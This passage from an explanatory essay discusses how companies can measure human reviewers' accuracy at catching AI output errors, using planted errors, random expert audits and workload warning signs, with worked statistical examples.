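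Mitchell and colleagues propose the same method for AI review but don't report testing it. A company would put known errors into an AI's output, and a reviewer who missed them would take a break, change tasks or get more training. The closest evidence comes from the programming study, in which the researchers had planted the silent defects. Participants fixed more of them after seeing how their earlier programs had performed, but practice could explain some of that gain.

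Planted errors should mainly lower the criterion. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 10 real errors and the company adds 42 more, so that 5% are wrong. If the reviewer in the table adjusts fully to that rate, they catch about three of the real errors instead of one and wrongly reject about seven correct outputs instead of fewer than one. Planting errors is then worthwhile only if missing an error is at least about three times as bad as rejecting a correct output. Feedback might also raise sensitivity by teaching reviewers what errors look like, but the calculation doesn't include that.

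The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones. Participants in the study by Beck and colleagues caught most typing mistakes but missed most errors that required understanding the rules, so a company that planted only typing mistakes would overestimate how many of the AI's errors its reviewers catch. It would also have to keep planted errors from reaching customers or ending up in the AI's training data.

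A planted-error test should also include outputs known to be correct, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects everything would get the best score. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge further risks. The records are a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use against reviewers, and people who know how they are scored may focus on raising their scores instead of reviewing well. A reviewer might learn to recognize the planted errors by their style and check everything else less carefully.

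### What a large number of decisions makes possible

A company can plant known errors in AI outputs to estimate how often a reviewer catches them, but there is no equivalent test for how often a particular eyewitness is right. The estimate takes more data than a manager might expect. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. At 200 outputs a day and 42 planted errors for every 1,000 real outputs, collecting 100 results would take about two and a half weeks.

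Random audits can find the kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Suppose experts blindly re-examine 300 outputs a reviewer approved and find no errors. If the experts catch every error, the error rate among approved outputs is probably below 1%. If they catch only 80%, the limit is 1.25%. The sample has to be random, because an audit of customer complaints misses the errors that customers didn't notice.

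Companies could also look for warning signs in records they already have. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers spend less time on each output while approving just as many, or disagree with the AI less often as the day goes on. These signs are ambiguous, because someone who speeds up may have stopped looking or may have become better at the job, and fewer disagreements could mean that the AI has improved. A manager who sees the approval rate climb can plant some errors, or have a colleague blindly review a sample, before deciding on the cause.
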